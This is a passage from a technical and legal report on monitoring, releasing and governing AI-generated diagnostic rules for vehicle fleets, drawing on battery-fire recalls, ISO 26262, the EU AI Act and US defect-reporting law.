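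A maker can catch some of this decay in advance. Whenever a control unit gets new software, a program can list every rule that uses a code the update changed, and engineers can rerun the tests for those rules. But this only works for documented changes.

### Releasing a rule in stages

After a silent trial, the maker can let the rule trigger messages to a small share of owners and widen the release as technicians confirm the flags. Suppose the rule would flag about 800 cars a year in a full fleet of 400,000. A first stage covering 5 per cent of the fleet would produce about ten flags in three months. Even if technicians found the fault in all ten cars, up to 26 per cent of flagged cars could still be sound, at 95 per cent confidence.

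Lowering that bound to 10 per cent requires 29 confirmed flags with no false alarms. Collecting them would take almost nine months with 5 per cent of the fleet, but less than eight weeks with 25 per cent. It therefore makes sense to base the length of each stage on the number of cars inspected rather than on a fixed period.

For a brake fault, the maker can't leave 95 per cent of owners without a warning for months. An expert could look at the flags from the rest of the fleet and phone the owners of cars that seem dangerous. Only the automatic messages would then go out in stages.

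Software problems can affect many drivers before the maker understands them. On 14 October 2025, FCA US, which makes Jeeps, opened an investigation into Wrangler plug-in hybrids that had lost drive power, possibly because of an over-the-air update. According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, phoned the same day to report more than 200 complaints. A diagnostic rule that only sends messages can't stop a car, but a faulty one could send many drivers to workshops just as quickly.

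Each rule also needs a named engineer as its owner, who receives the notes on software changes and has the authority to suspend the rule. The owner should review it on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, and whenever a new model, supplier or software version arrives. Without fixed dates, a rule that has stopped flagging cars could stay in use for years, because it causes no complaints. At two hours per review, two reviews a year for 474 rules would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a full-time job.

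### What should the owner measure?

| Measure | What a change can mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed repairs: share of inspected flagged cars in which the technician found the fault | A fall suggests more false alarms | The technician may have replaced the suggested part without examining it |
| No fault found: share in which the technician found nothing wrong | A rise suggests more false alarms | An intermittent fault may not appear in the workshop |
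| Repeat visits: share of repaired cars that store the same codes again within 90 days | A rise suggests a wrong cause or a poor repair | The owner may have gone to another garage |
| Technician overrides: share of flagged cars in which the technician rejected the suggested repair | A rise suggests a wrong label or an unfamiliar variant | A low rate may mean that technicians follow the label without checking |
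| Flag rate by software version | A jump or drop after an update suggests that a code has changed | A small group of cars produces few flags |

Comparing confirmed repairs with repeat visits can reveal errors in either measure. If the rule wrongly blames the ABS module, technicians might replace the module in 95 of 100 flagged cars and record 95 confirmed repairs. But if 40 of those cars come back with the same codes, those repairs were probably wrongly labeled as confirmed. The maker should count a repair as confirmed only if the technician recorded what the part looked like and the codes did not return.

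Norton and colleagues' design for diagnostic models automatically generates a defect report on a model when its predictions contradict what happens in maintenance, including visits where no fault is found. A carmaker could do the same for its rules, although a single visit where no fault is found proves little if the fault comes and goes.

### When does a jump in flags call for an alarm?

Suppose the ABS rule flags 16 new cars in a typical week. The count will vary by chance. If the flags are independent of one another, it follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k flags when the expected number is λ:

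P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

The owner might set the alert at the lowest weekly number of flags that would be reached by chance in fewer than one week in 400. If 16 flags are expected in a week, the alert would be set at 29.

Now suppose 20,000 of the 400,000 cars receive a software update that makes dtc2 appear too easily. The rule should flag 0.8 of these cars a week, but it flags eight:

| Group | Cars | Expected flags | Alert level | Flags this week | Alert? |
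|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 400,000 | 16 | 29 | 23 | no |
| Updated cars | 20,000 | 0.8 | 5 | 8 | yes |

The updated cars produce eight flags in a week, ten times the normal rate. Chance alone would produce eight or more in only about one week in 500,000. But the fleet-wide total stays well below its alert level, so the owner needs a separate alert for each software version.

A drop in flags takes much longer to notice. If the update stops the control units from storing dtc1, the rule flags none of the updated cars, but there would also be no flags in 45 per cent of normal weeks. It would take eight weeks without a flag for chance to become as unlikely an explanation as it is at the alert level. Engineers shouldn't wait that long, because they can disconnect the module in an updated test car and see whether the rule flags it.

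With 474 rules that each have 16 expected flags, chance alone would set off about one alert a week, which a small team can handle. Real flags are less regular than the formula assumes, because a cold week weakens batteries across the whole fleet, so the owner should compare each week with the same season in earlier years, and updated cars with similar cars that don't yet have the update.

### Missed faults stay hidden

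All of these measures start with flagged cars, so they miss a faulty car that the rule doesn't flag unless the maker learns of it some other way.

Random inspections do little to reveal rare faults that a rule misses. Suppose one car in 10,000 has a fault and technicians inspect 3,000 unflagged cars. Even if the rule caught nothing, they would find only 0.3 faulty cars on average, and there is a 74 per cent chance that they would find none. A manager could easily mistake a clean inspection for proof that the rule works. The technicians would need to inspect about 30,000 cars for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one faulty car.

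Engineers can find more faulty cars per inspection by choosing unflagged cars that are more likely to have the fault, such as those with dtc1 but not dtc2, or those from the production batch with the most confirmed cases. If the fault is 50 times as common among these cars, 3,000 inspections would find about 15 faulty ones when the rule catches nothing. But engineers can choose such cars only if they already suspect how the rule fails.

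The maker therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the rule. Warranty claims can show repairs that nobody connected with the fault. Reports of fires and crashes can reveal the most serious misses, though only after the harm. Engineers can also disassemble parts, a process called a teardown.

### Three searches for dangerous batteries

General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover and FCA US each tried to use software to find the dangerous high-voltage batteries in a group of cars, to avoid replacing them all. No language model is known to have written any of these algorithms, and they differ from fleet rules over fault codes because they ran inside the cars and monitored the batteries directly. But like those rules, they gave no signal when they missed a fault.

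General Motors recalled 50,932 Chevrolet Bolts in November 2020, after confirming five fires that appeared to come from the battery. According to General Motors' *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-701* (2021), the likely cause was one or more rare manufacturing defects in the cells. The company temporarily limited charging to 90 per cent. From late April 2021, dealers tested the batteries, replaced modules that failed, and installed software to detect later problems.

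On 2 July 2021, General Motors learned from a media report that a Bolt with the final remedy had allegedly burned, and on 13 July it heard of another. An examination confirmed that the battery was the likely source of the first fire, but the second car was unavailable for inspection. The company told owners to return to the 90 per cent limit whether or not they had the new software. It then decided to replace the defective modules, according to General Motors' *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-560* (2021). This recall covered 50,413 cars at first and 57,414 after an amendment in September. A fire in a car outside that group led to a further recall of newer Bolts, according to NHTSA's *Electric Vehicle Battery Fires* (2022).

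According to NHTSA's summary, information from the diagnostic software update did help General Motors and its battery supplier find the cause, which was two defects in the same cell. In June 2023, General Motors again chose diagnostic software as the final remedy for certain Bolts from the 2020 to 2022 model years (*High Voltage Battery May Melt or Burn*, 2023). This time, according to the company's letter to owners, the software limited charging to 80 per cent until the car had covered about 6,200 miles without an anomaly. The limit gives some protection while the software gathers data, but software that has missed a fault could still lift the limit.

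Jaguar Land Rover recalled 6,422 electric I-Paces in 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-369* (2023) describes software that monitors the battery and, if it detects a risk, warns the driver and limits charging to 75 per cent. Some workshops did not install the software correctly. A later release for cars from the 2019 and 2020 model years lacked part of the required detection because of a diagnostic error, according to JLR's dealer bulletin *Battery Energy Control Module (BECM)* (2025).

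Three Jaguar I-Paces from the 2019 model year burned in the United States after software updates, one in January 2024 and two in July. In August, Jaguar Land Rover recalled 2,760 cars from that year and limited them to 80 per cent charge, and in November it decided to buy them back. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V633* (2025) warns that owners with the software believed their cars were protected when they might not be. In January 2026, after more reports from other countries, the company decided to recall another 2,278 I-Paces. It limited these to 90 per cent charge while it developed a permanent remedy. According to Jaguar Land Rover's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V067* (2026), it knew of no US fires among these cars after the software update.

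Jeep's first remedy was the closest to a diagnostic rule. Under FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-787* (2023), dealers updated the battery software of Wrangler plug-in hybrids and replaced the battery pack if the software set a fault code. Three updated cars later burned, and FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V720* (2025) calls the remedy ineffective at detecting certain abnormalities. FCA US revised the software and recalled more cars. After nine fires in cars with this second remedy, FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V741* (2025) reached the same conclusion about it.

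| Jeep recall | Cars | Fires after the previous remedy | Warranty claims | Field reports | New remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 32,125 | – | 0 | 8 | Software, and a new pack if a code sets |
| September 2024 | 154,032 | 3 | 1 | 13 | Revised software, and a new pack if needed |
| October 2025 | 320,068 | 9 | 0 | 19 | New software, and a new pack if needed |

FCA US also knew of ten fires in cars whose cells came from outside the range covered by the second recall. So the software missed some dangerous batteries, and the maker had defined the affected group too narrowly. A diagnostic rule can likewise miss faults in the vehicles it checks, or be applied to too few vehicles.

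All three companies released their first software before they fully understood the defect. Engineers can only program software to look for signs they know about, so a rule for a fault with an unknown cause should be temporary and shouldn't replace other precautions. A charge limit reduces the risk even in cars whose defect the software can't detect.

The recall reports don't give the number of dangerous batteries the software caught, so nobody can calculate its sensitivity from them. Fires reveal only a fraction of the defects. FCA US estimates that 5 per cent of the 320,068 Jeeps, or about 16,000, have the defect, but in October 2025 it knew of only 19 fires across the two groups.

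### Who noticed the misses?

Warranty data would have been almost useless for the Jeeps. Each recall had at most one claim, probably because a burned car does not go to a dealer for a normal repair. Field reports were much more informative.

No single source had every report of a Bolt fire either. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it had received 12 reports and General Motors had received 19. Removing duplicates left 24, so seven reports were in both collections and General Motors lacked five. The method for estimating what two reviewers both miss gives a total of 12 × 19 / 7, or about 33, which would mean that about nine fires were reported to neither. This estimate is rough because the two collections weren't independent and not every reported fire began in the battery.

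Samsung SDI, the battery supplier, tore down a burned Jeep pack with cells from outside the recalled range and found the same defect, which showed that the problem was wider than expected. Engineers likewise need to examine parts from cars that a diagnostic rule did not flag, to check for faults the rule missed.

### Suspending a rule and tracing its cars

The owner should decide before release what will trigger action:

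| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An unflagged car has a dangerous fault | Stop treating unflagged cars as sound and add another precaution, but keep the rule running |
| No-fault-found results pass a set limit | Stop automatic messages and have an expert check each flag |
| An update changes a code in the rule | Suspend the rule on updated cars until it passes its tests, and use another check meanwhile |
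| Repeat visits show that the label is wrong | Withdraw the repair advice but keep the flags |

Switching off a rule that missed a fault would usually make things worse, because the maker would no longer detect the faults that the rule does catch. General Motors took a safer course with the Bolt when it told owners to limit charging whether or not their cars had the software.

If a new version of a rule performs badly, the maker can roll back to the previous one. This takes minutes if the rule runs on a server, but the old version may no longer work well with current software, so engineers should test it first. A rollback doesn't undo what the withdrawn version already caused, such as a needless repair or an owner's mistaken belief that the brakes are sound.

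To trace those cars, the maker needs to keep the fault codes, software version, rule version, date and result for every car checked, including those the rule didn't flag. Suppose engineers withdraw an ABS rule that lacked the exception for the wheel-speed signal. They can run the corrected rule on the stored codes and find the sixty cars with corroded connectors that the old version missed. The maker should contact those owners first, then any owners who paid for needless repairs. Cars that had stopped sending data need a separate list, because the maker has no current data to check.

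The battery recalls show that such records can be wrong. General Motors found that its service system could accept a warranty claim for the Bolt software even if the installation was incomplete. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-481* (2024), the company used service records to identify 72 cars where this had happened and began changing the system to prevent it.

A few months later, General Motors found another 107 cars that might lack the software because a service tool had failed to warn technicians about interrupted installations. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-812* (2024), the company discovered the problem when one customer's car stayed at the 80 per cent charge limit for too long. Without that visible limit, the customer would have had no obvious reason to complain. The company traced the cars through the tool's logs, which had recorded the interruptions.

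Jaguar Land Rover discovered in November 2025 that it had left one I-Pace out of its buy-back campaign because the car had been exported from the United States. A search for cars checked with a withdrawn rule should therefore start from the vehicle identification numbers in the rule's records, not from a list of cars currently in one country.

The maker also has to remove the withdrawn rule from the collection the agent searches, or the agent could copy the mistake into its next candidate. Records of needless repairs need correcting too, or engineers may later use those repairs as confirmed cases to test the replacement rule.

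## What do safety standards and the law require?

Neither EU nor US vehicle law specifically requires a person to approve a diagnostic rule written by a language model. The main safety standards are voluntary and cover the electronics inside the car, so they mostly don't apply to a rule on the carmaker's server. Whether a person or a language model wrote the rule, the carmaker must by law report and fix a safety defect once it knows of one, and it may have to compensate people injured by a defective product.

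A standard binds a carmaker only if a law or contract adopts it, but a court may still treat it as evidence of what a careful maker would do. None of the texts below mentions diagnostic rules written by a language model, so applying them to such rules is partly inference.

| Instrument | Binding? | Does it reach a rule on the maker's server? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, on the safety of vehicle electronics | No | Only indirectly |
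| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in vehicles | No | It considers the rule's effect on the car, but not how the maker develops it |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI and functional safety | No, and still a draft in June 2026 | Yes, if the rule is part of a safety function |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Possibly, but its article on human oversight doesn't apply directly |
| UN Regulation 156, on software updates | Yes, where countries apply it | No, unless the maker installs the rule in the car |
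| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national law | Probably |
| US defect-reporting law | Yes | It covers the defects that the rule reveals |

### How ISO 26262 rates a danger

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for preventing harm from vehicle electronics that malfunction. Its 2018 edition covers systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. In a hazard analysis, engineers rate each combination of malfunction and driving situation on three scales:

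- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are probably fatal or that people may not survive.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how common the driving situation is. E2 means less than 1 per cent of operating time, and E4 means more than 10 per cent.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and measures how easily the driver or others can avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than 90 per cent of them would manage it.

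Together, the ratings determine the safety level, which is either QM or one of the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) A to D. If none of the ratings is zero, engineers can find the level by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. The ratings in these examples are invented:

| Hazardous event | Ratings | Level |
|---|---|---|
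| The wheels lock during an emergency stop on a wet road | S3, E2, C3 | B |
| A false alarm cuts a car's drive power on a motorway | S3, E4, C2 | C |
| The driver gets a needless message about a seat heater | S0 | QM |

Exposure in the first row measures how often people brake hard on wet roads, not how often connectors corrode. A rule that misses a corroded connector therefore leaves the exposure rating unchanged, even though it means the car is driven with the fault for longer.

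The rule itself needs a safety level only if someone relies on it for safety. If engineers argue that the ABS is safe enough because a fleet rule will find every failing connector within a week, the rule becomes part of the protection against a level B hazard, and they have to develop it with the care that level requires. But ISO 26262 covers only the vehicle, so it offers no ready method for including a server in that protection. It is safer to give the car its own monitor and warning lamp so that it doesn't need the rule. The standard then sets no requirements for the rule's accuracy.

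The case in the second row is different because a part of the car has to receive the command to cut the power. That part falls under ISO 26262 wherever the command comes from. Engineers could design it to ignore such a command while the car is moving.

### How much confidence does the rule generator deserve?

ISO 26262 covers some software outside the car. Part 8 has a method for deciding how far engineers can trust a software tool, such as a compiler, when they develop a safety-related system. The method would apply to a rule-generating agent if the maker put the generated rule into a safety-related control unit. A maker could also follow it voluntarily for a rule that runs on a server.

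1. **Tool impact.** If a malfunction of the tool can neither introduce an error into the product nor hide one, the rating is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2.
2. **Tool error detection.** TD1 means high confidence that the development process will prevent or detect the tool's errors. TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else.
3. **Tool confidence level.** TI1 or TD1 leads to TCL1, for which the tool needs no qualification. TI2 leads to TCL2 in combination with TD2 and to TCL3 in combination with TD3. The higher the number, the more evidence the tool needs.

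The agent's impact is clearly TI2, because an exception that it forgets will be missing from the rule. The result therefore depends on what people do with the candidate:

| What happens to the candidate | Detection | Confidence level | Qualify the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes straight into the car | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |
| An expert reads the rule and the agent's reasons | TD2 at best | TCL2 or TCL3 | Yes |
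| Experts work out the expected codes first, and the rule passes the same tests as hand-written software, including injected faults | Arguably TD1 | TCL1 | No |

These ratings are a judgement, since the standard gives no percentages for "high" and "medium". In the earlier example, reviewers catch 80 per cent of wrong rules, so 6 of 30 reach approval, which would be hard to call high confidence. A maker that claims TD1 should be able to support the claim with its reviewers' catch rate on planted rules.

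The method also lets a team claim TCL1, and so avoid qualifying the agent, by writing that experts will check every rule thoroughly. If the queue then grows until each reviewer has half an hour per rule, the claim is no longer true, but the tool keeps its classification until someone reassesses it. The argument for TD1 should therefore include how much time reviewers have.

A solver that checks the rules needs its own rating. It can't insert an error into a rule, but it could fail to report one, so its impact is also TI2.

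If the agent does need qualification, the standard offers four methods. TASKING, which makes compilers for car software, summarises how strongly the standard recommends each:

| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C with TCL2 | ASIL C with TCL3 | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
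| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development under a safety standard | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

All four methods are difficult to apply to a language model. Confidence from use requires a record of the same version doing similar work, so a carmaker that replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a newer model would have to build a new record. A carmaker usually can't inspect how an AI company trained its model, and AI companies don't normally develop general-purpose models under a vehicle safety standard. Validation is the most practical option. The carmaker could have the agent reconstruct known rules, as in the CAREP test, and measure its errors. But the agent may write a different rule each time it gets the same data, and good results on known faults don't show how it will handle a new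 one.

The standard's idea of a tool malfunction also fits language models poorly, because a model can leave out a code in normal operation, whereas a compiler that drops a condition is broken. Siddique argues that qualification under Part 8 addresses whether a deterministic tool is correct but overlooks how the tool's output affects the people who use it, and therefore calls for qualifying whole workflows.

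### Independent reviews and duties after the sale

ISO 26262 also requires confirmation reviews. In these, someone checks whether a key document, such as the safety case for a braking system, meets the standard and contains enough evidence. A confirmation review doesn't replace the technical review of a rule, but its levels of independence are useful for both:

| Level | Who may carry out the review |
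|---|---|
| I0 | The review is advisable, and if it takes place, the reviewer is someone other than the author |
| I1 | The review is mandatory, and the reviewer is someone other than the author |
| I2 | The reviewer is outside the author's team and has a different direct superior |
| I3 | The reviewer is independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

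The final functional safety assessment needs I2 at level C and I3 at level D. A brake engineer whose manager also runs the agent project could meet I1 but not I2. I3 also excludes a reviewer whose department decides when to release the rule. The levels describe people, so a second language model checking the first would presumably not meet any of them.

Parts 2 and 7 of the standard require a process for monitoring vehicles after they are sold, along with instructions for maintenance and repair. The maker has to collect reports of possible safety problems, analyse them and act where necessary. A fleet rule can be part of that process, and a wrong label such as "ABS module defective" can end up in a repair instruction. The standard sets no minimum sensitivity for such a rule, so a maker could have all the required procedures in place and still miss dangerous cars.

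### Two standards for AI, one of them unfinished

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 to AI systems inside cars. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is quicker to publish than a full international standard. It also considers how AI outside the car can affect the car's safety, and one of its examples is field monitoring, which is very close to what a fleet rule does. But it does not cover how to develop that outside AI. Engineers may use the document as a reference if their field has no guidance of its own.

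ISO/PAS 8800 also states that it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. A rule generator is therefore outside its direct scope, both because it is a tool and because its AI isn't part of the car.

Clause 15 concerns confidence in the frameworks and tools that engineers use to develop AI models. It could help a maker assess the software that trains CAREP's two neural networks, but it doesn't cover an agent that writes Boolean rules, because such an agent is an AI tool for producing ordinary software.

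The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) sorts AI by how engineers use it. Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside a safety function, the B levels for AI that helps to develop one, and level C for AI that may affect safety indirectly. According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance that corresponds to A1, A2 and C. That leaves out the B levels, where a rule generator would belong if its rules go into a safety function.

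Parts of ISO/PAS 8800 are still useful. Its chapter on operation covers field data, the evaluation of new risks, countermeasures, and new approval after retraining. A maker could apply the same steps whenever it changes the agent's model or prompt.

ISO plans to revise the document. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* is a planned series of full standards. Its first part, on definitions, entered the work programme on 7 October 2026. ISO received the proposal for a second part, on general requirements, in March. The stated scope of both parts is systems installed in vehicles, so the new series may leave the same gap.

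ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a better match. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project summary from the German standards body, lists three uses that Part 1 covers: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design, develop and verify safety functions. The third would include a language model that writes diagnostic rules, if those rules are part of a safety function. Engineers are meant to apply TS 22440 together with the safety standard for their field, which for cars is ISO 26262.

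Annex C of the draft covers the classification and qualification of AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a June workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems. The slides list the whole document as a draft. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of use, closed on 11 April 2026. National standards bodies can still request major changes at that stage, so it would be unwise to build an approval procedure around the draft's current tool classes. Siddique also thinks Annex C needs a model of how a tool's output narrows an expert's thinking.

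Until a final version appears, TR 5469 is the closest published ISO/IEC document. It offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a maker cannot claim to comply with it.

### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight?

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to AI in cars, but its requirements closely fit the review of diagnostic rules. People who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system.

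The reason is how the Act treats products that already have their own safety laws. Before a maker can sell a new type of car in the EU, an authority has to approve it under type-approval law. The AI Act lists that law in Section B of Annex I, along with the laws on aircraft and trains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. For high-risk AI in Section B products, it leaves only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 fully in force, a list that does not include Article 14.

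Vehicle law could still come to require human oversight. Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, into account when it adopts certain detailed rules on vehicles. Both articles have applied since 27 July 2026, but carmakers have no duty under them until the Commission adopts such rules, and the articles set no deadline for that. The amendments moved machinery to Section B as well, but they require the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law that will apply by 2 August 2028.

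It is also uncertain whether a rule-generating agent would be high-risk. The Act sets two conditions: the AI system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. Type approval should satisfy the second condition, so the main question is what counts as a safety component.

Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting the maintenance could hurt someone, and gives the example of AI that detects worn safety-related parts. Under the draft, the system can be a remote service, and its failures include false positives and false negatives. An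 agent that looks for brake faults fits this description fairly well, but one that looks for faulty seat heaters probably doesn't.

A maker could object that the agent never examines the cars on the road, because it only proposes a formula, which a person approves and ordinary software applies. On this view, the agent is a design tool, and the finished rule is too simple to be an AI system. The draft guidelines don't discuss AI that writes a component without being part of it. The objection is strongest if a person actually reviews each candidate formula. If every candidate goes live automatically, the agent in effect decides which cars the maker warns.

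The guidelines were written for consultation in May 2026, before the amendments became law. The amendments made four changes that matter here:

| Subject | Before | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component | The definition did not explain "safety function" | The purpose has to be to prevent or reduce risk. AI solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or quality control doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety |
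| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products | No specific article | Member states may allow them, under a plan that the company agrees with an authority |
| AI literacy | Companies had to ensure that staff had enough | Companies have to support its development, without guaranteeing any level |

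The AI literacy duty applies generally to companies that use AI, so it should cover an agent that isn't high-risk. But it isn't on the list of articles that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Read literally, the Act would have the odd result of requiring a carmaker to support AI literacy among people who review seat-heater rules but not among those who review brake rules.

### When a rule becomes a software update

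UN Regulation 156 is binding for new cars in the EU and other countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. It requires carmakers to have a management system for software updates, and an authority must assess the system and certify it for up to three years. Before each update, the carmaker must identify the vehicles concerned, check that the new software is compatible with their other systems, and determine whether it affects safety or anything covered by the type approval. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

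The regulation covers software in the vehicle, so editing a rule on a server requires none of these checks. If the same rule runs in a control unit, every correction is a software update, which gives makers another reason to keep rules on servers. But a driver whom the rule fails to warn is in the same danger either way, so it makes sense to apply the main steps to server rules too, by recording each version, listing the affected models and testing the change before release.

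The regulation also requires a maker to know which software versions are in its cars, which makes it easier to monitor rules by version.

### Who pays if a rule fails?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so for years two cars with the same fault and the same fleet rule may fall under different regimes. Both directives make a manufacturer liable without proof of negligence, but the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

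The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. It also treats a digital service as a component if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. The directive's examples include a service that tracks a person's health through a device's sensors. If a carmaker sells remote fault detection as a function of the car, the server and its rules could well count as a component too.

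Suppose the ABS rule misses a corroded connector, and the driver is hurt when the wheels lock. The driver might win without mentioning the rule, because the connector itself may be defective. But a maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the car, and corrosion takes years to develop. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect lies in software or a related service that the maker still controls, so the driver's lawyer would have good reason to look at the rule.

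Courts can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. The review file could then matter, because it might show that two experts examined the near-miss cars, or that one person approved forty rules in an afternoon. Careful review makes a defective rule less likely, but it isn't a defence in itself, because the claim doesn't depend on negligence.

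The directive covers death, injury, damage to most private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself or purely financial losses. An owner who pays for an ABS module because of a false alarm would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

### When a rule reveals a safety defect

A diagnostic rule that works can also create legal duties by revealing a defect. In the United States, a carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify NHTSA within five working days of that decision. The Part 573 reports on the Bolt, I-Pace and Wrangler batteries are such notices. The carmaker then normally has 60 days to notify owners, and it must offer a free remedy.

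The five days don't start when a rule flags its first car, because the flag may be a false alarm. But a maker can't postpone its decision indefinitely. In a 1983 case against General Motors, a federal court held that a manufacturer can't escape its duty by declining to decide whether a defect is related to safety. If technicians open 50 flagged connectors, find corrosion in 45 and see that the wheels can lock, the maker would find it hard to justify months of further study. A defect can also be established without a crash. US courts have recognised a defect when the number of failures was more than negligible, and they are likely to require fewer failures when the danger is greater.

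A maker also can't avoid a recall by messaging the owners of flagged cars and repairing only those cars. If a defect is related to safety, the maker has to notify the owners of all affected vehicles, including those the rule hasn't flagged. Software can be part of the remedy, as it was for the Jeeps, but the maker has to report the campaign to NHTSA, and the remedy has to work.

Other US duties apply before anyone has identified a safety defect:

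- **Copies of messages.** A maker has to send NHTSA copies of notices about a defect that go to more than one owner or dealer, whether or not the defect is related to safety. Automatic messages about corroded connectors would probably count.
- **Early warning reports.** Larger makers report every quarter on deaths, injuries, property damage, complaints, warranty claims and field reports. A flag on a server is probably not a field report, because the definition concerns communications from people and organisations such as employees, dealers and fleet operators. A technician's report on the flagged car would be one.
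- **Campaigns abroad.** If a maker starts a safety campaign in another country for cars substantially similar to ones it sells in the United States, it has to tell NHTSA within five working days.

EU law imposes a similar duty without the five-day limit. Under the type-approval regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a manufacturer whose vehicle presents a serious risk must immediately give the authorities details of the risk and its response.

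In 2014, General Motors paid $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty, for reporting a defective ignition switch too late. The maximum for a related series of violations is now more than $130 million.

Rule-generating agents raise a new question about when a company "learns" of a defect. Suppose an agent proposes a rule for a brake fault in March, and no employee reads the candidate until September. The maker could argue that it didn't know about the fault until then. But the candidate has a date and a list of affected cars, so a regulator could ask why nobody looked at it sooner. Until a court or NHTSA settles the question, a maker would be wise to have a person look at every candidate for a severe fault within days, even if the full review takes much longer.

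## Where does assistive use end and unacceptable risk begin?

Assistive use ends when a rule can affect vehicles before a competent person has had the time, evidence and authority to reject it. The risk is unacceptable if such a rule can remove a safeguard, for instance by passing a car with failing brakes as safe. A carmaker could more reasonably release rules without individual approval if the rules only add advice about minor faults and any mistakes are found quickly.

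None of the vehicle studies tests where this boundary lies. The closest precedents come from aviation and data centres, and the rest is argument.

### From an idea to an all-clear

| Use | Example | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas for an engineer | The agent suggests that lost contact and low voltage at the ABS module belong together | Waste an engineer's afternoon |
| An approved rule advises a workshop | The technician's screen suggests checking the connector | Send the technician to the wrong part first |
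| An approved rule orders repairs or warns drivers | Owners get a message, or the workshop has to replace the connector | Cause thousands of needless visits or repairs |
| An approved rule clears a car or replaces an inspection | Workshops stop opening connectors in unflagged cars | Leave a dangerous car on the road with nobody looking for the fault |
| A generated rule does any of this unapproved | The agent's formula goes live overnight | Cause the same harm before anyone has judged the rule |

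Unapproved output isn't always more dangerous than approved output. An unapproved suggestion to check a seat heater is less dangerous than an approved rule that wrongly reports that a car's brakes are sound. The brake rule still counts as assistive use if a competent person judged it properly, so assistive use can still be dangerous.

A rule can also become more dangerous without any change to its formula. Suppose the ABS rule starts as a tip for technicians. If the maker later pays warranty claims only for repairs that the rule suggests, technicians will be under pressure to follow it. If they stop opening connectors in unflagged cars because they expect the rule to catch any corrosion, it has replaced an inspection, although nobody decided that it should. An approval should therefore name the permitted use, and any other use should require separate approval.

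### Four levels of autonomy and three of impact

A framework from the FZI Research Center for Information Technology in Germany separates how independently a language model works from how much damage its mistakes can do. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, define four levels of autonomy:

- **Level 0, assisted.** The model improves what the user gives it.
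- **Level 1, guided.** The model proposes ideas of its own, and an engineer reviews and approves each one.
- **Level 2, supervised.** The model carries out tasks by itself while people monitor it and step in if necessary.
- **Level 3, fully automated.** People use the output directly, without checking it.

Impact is low if the consequences of a mistake are minimal or reversible, and medium if the mistake can spread into later work. It is high if the model directly influences a product's design or behaviour and a mistake could have severe consequences. Together, autonomy and impact give a minimal, low, medium or high risk. The placements here are inferences from these definitions and the paper's two worked examples:

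| Use | Autonomy | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas for an engineer | 1 | Low | Minimal |
| Approved rule advises a workshop | 1 | Medium | Low |
| Approved rule orders repairs or warns drivers | 1 | Medium or high | Low or medium |
| Approved rule clears a car or replaces an inspection | 1 | High | Medium |
| Unapproved rule suggests checking a seat heater | 3 | Low | Low or medium |
| Unapproved rule warns about brakes or clears a car | 3 | High | High |

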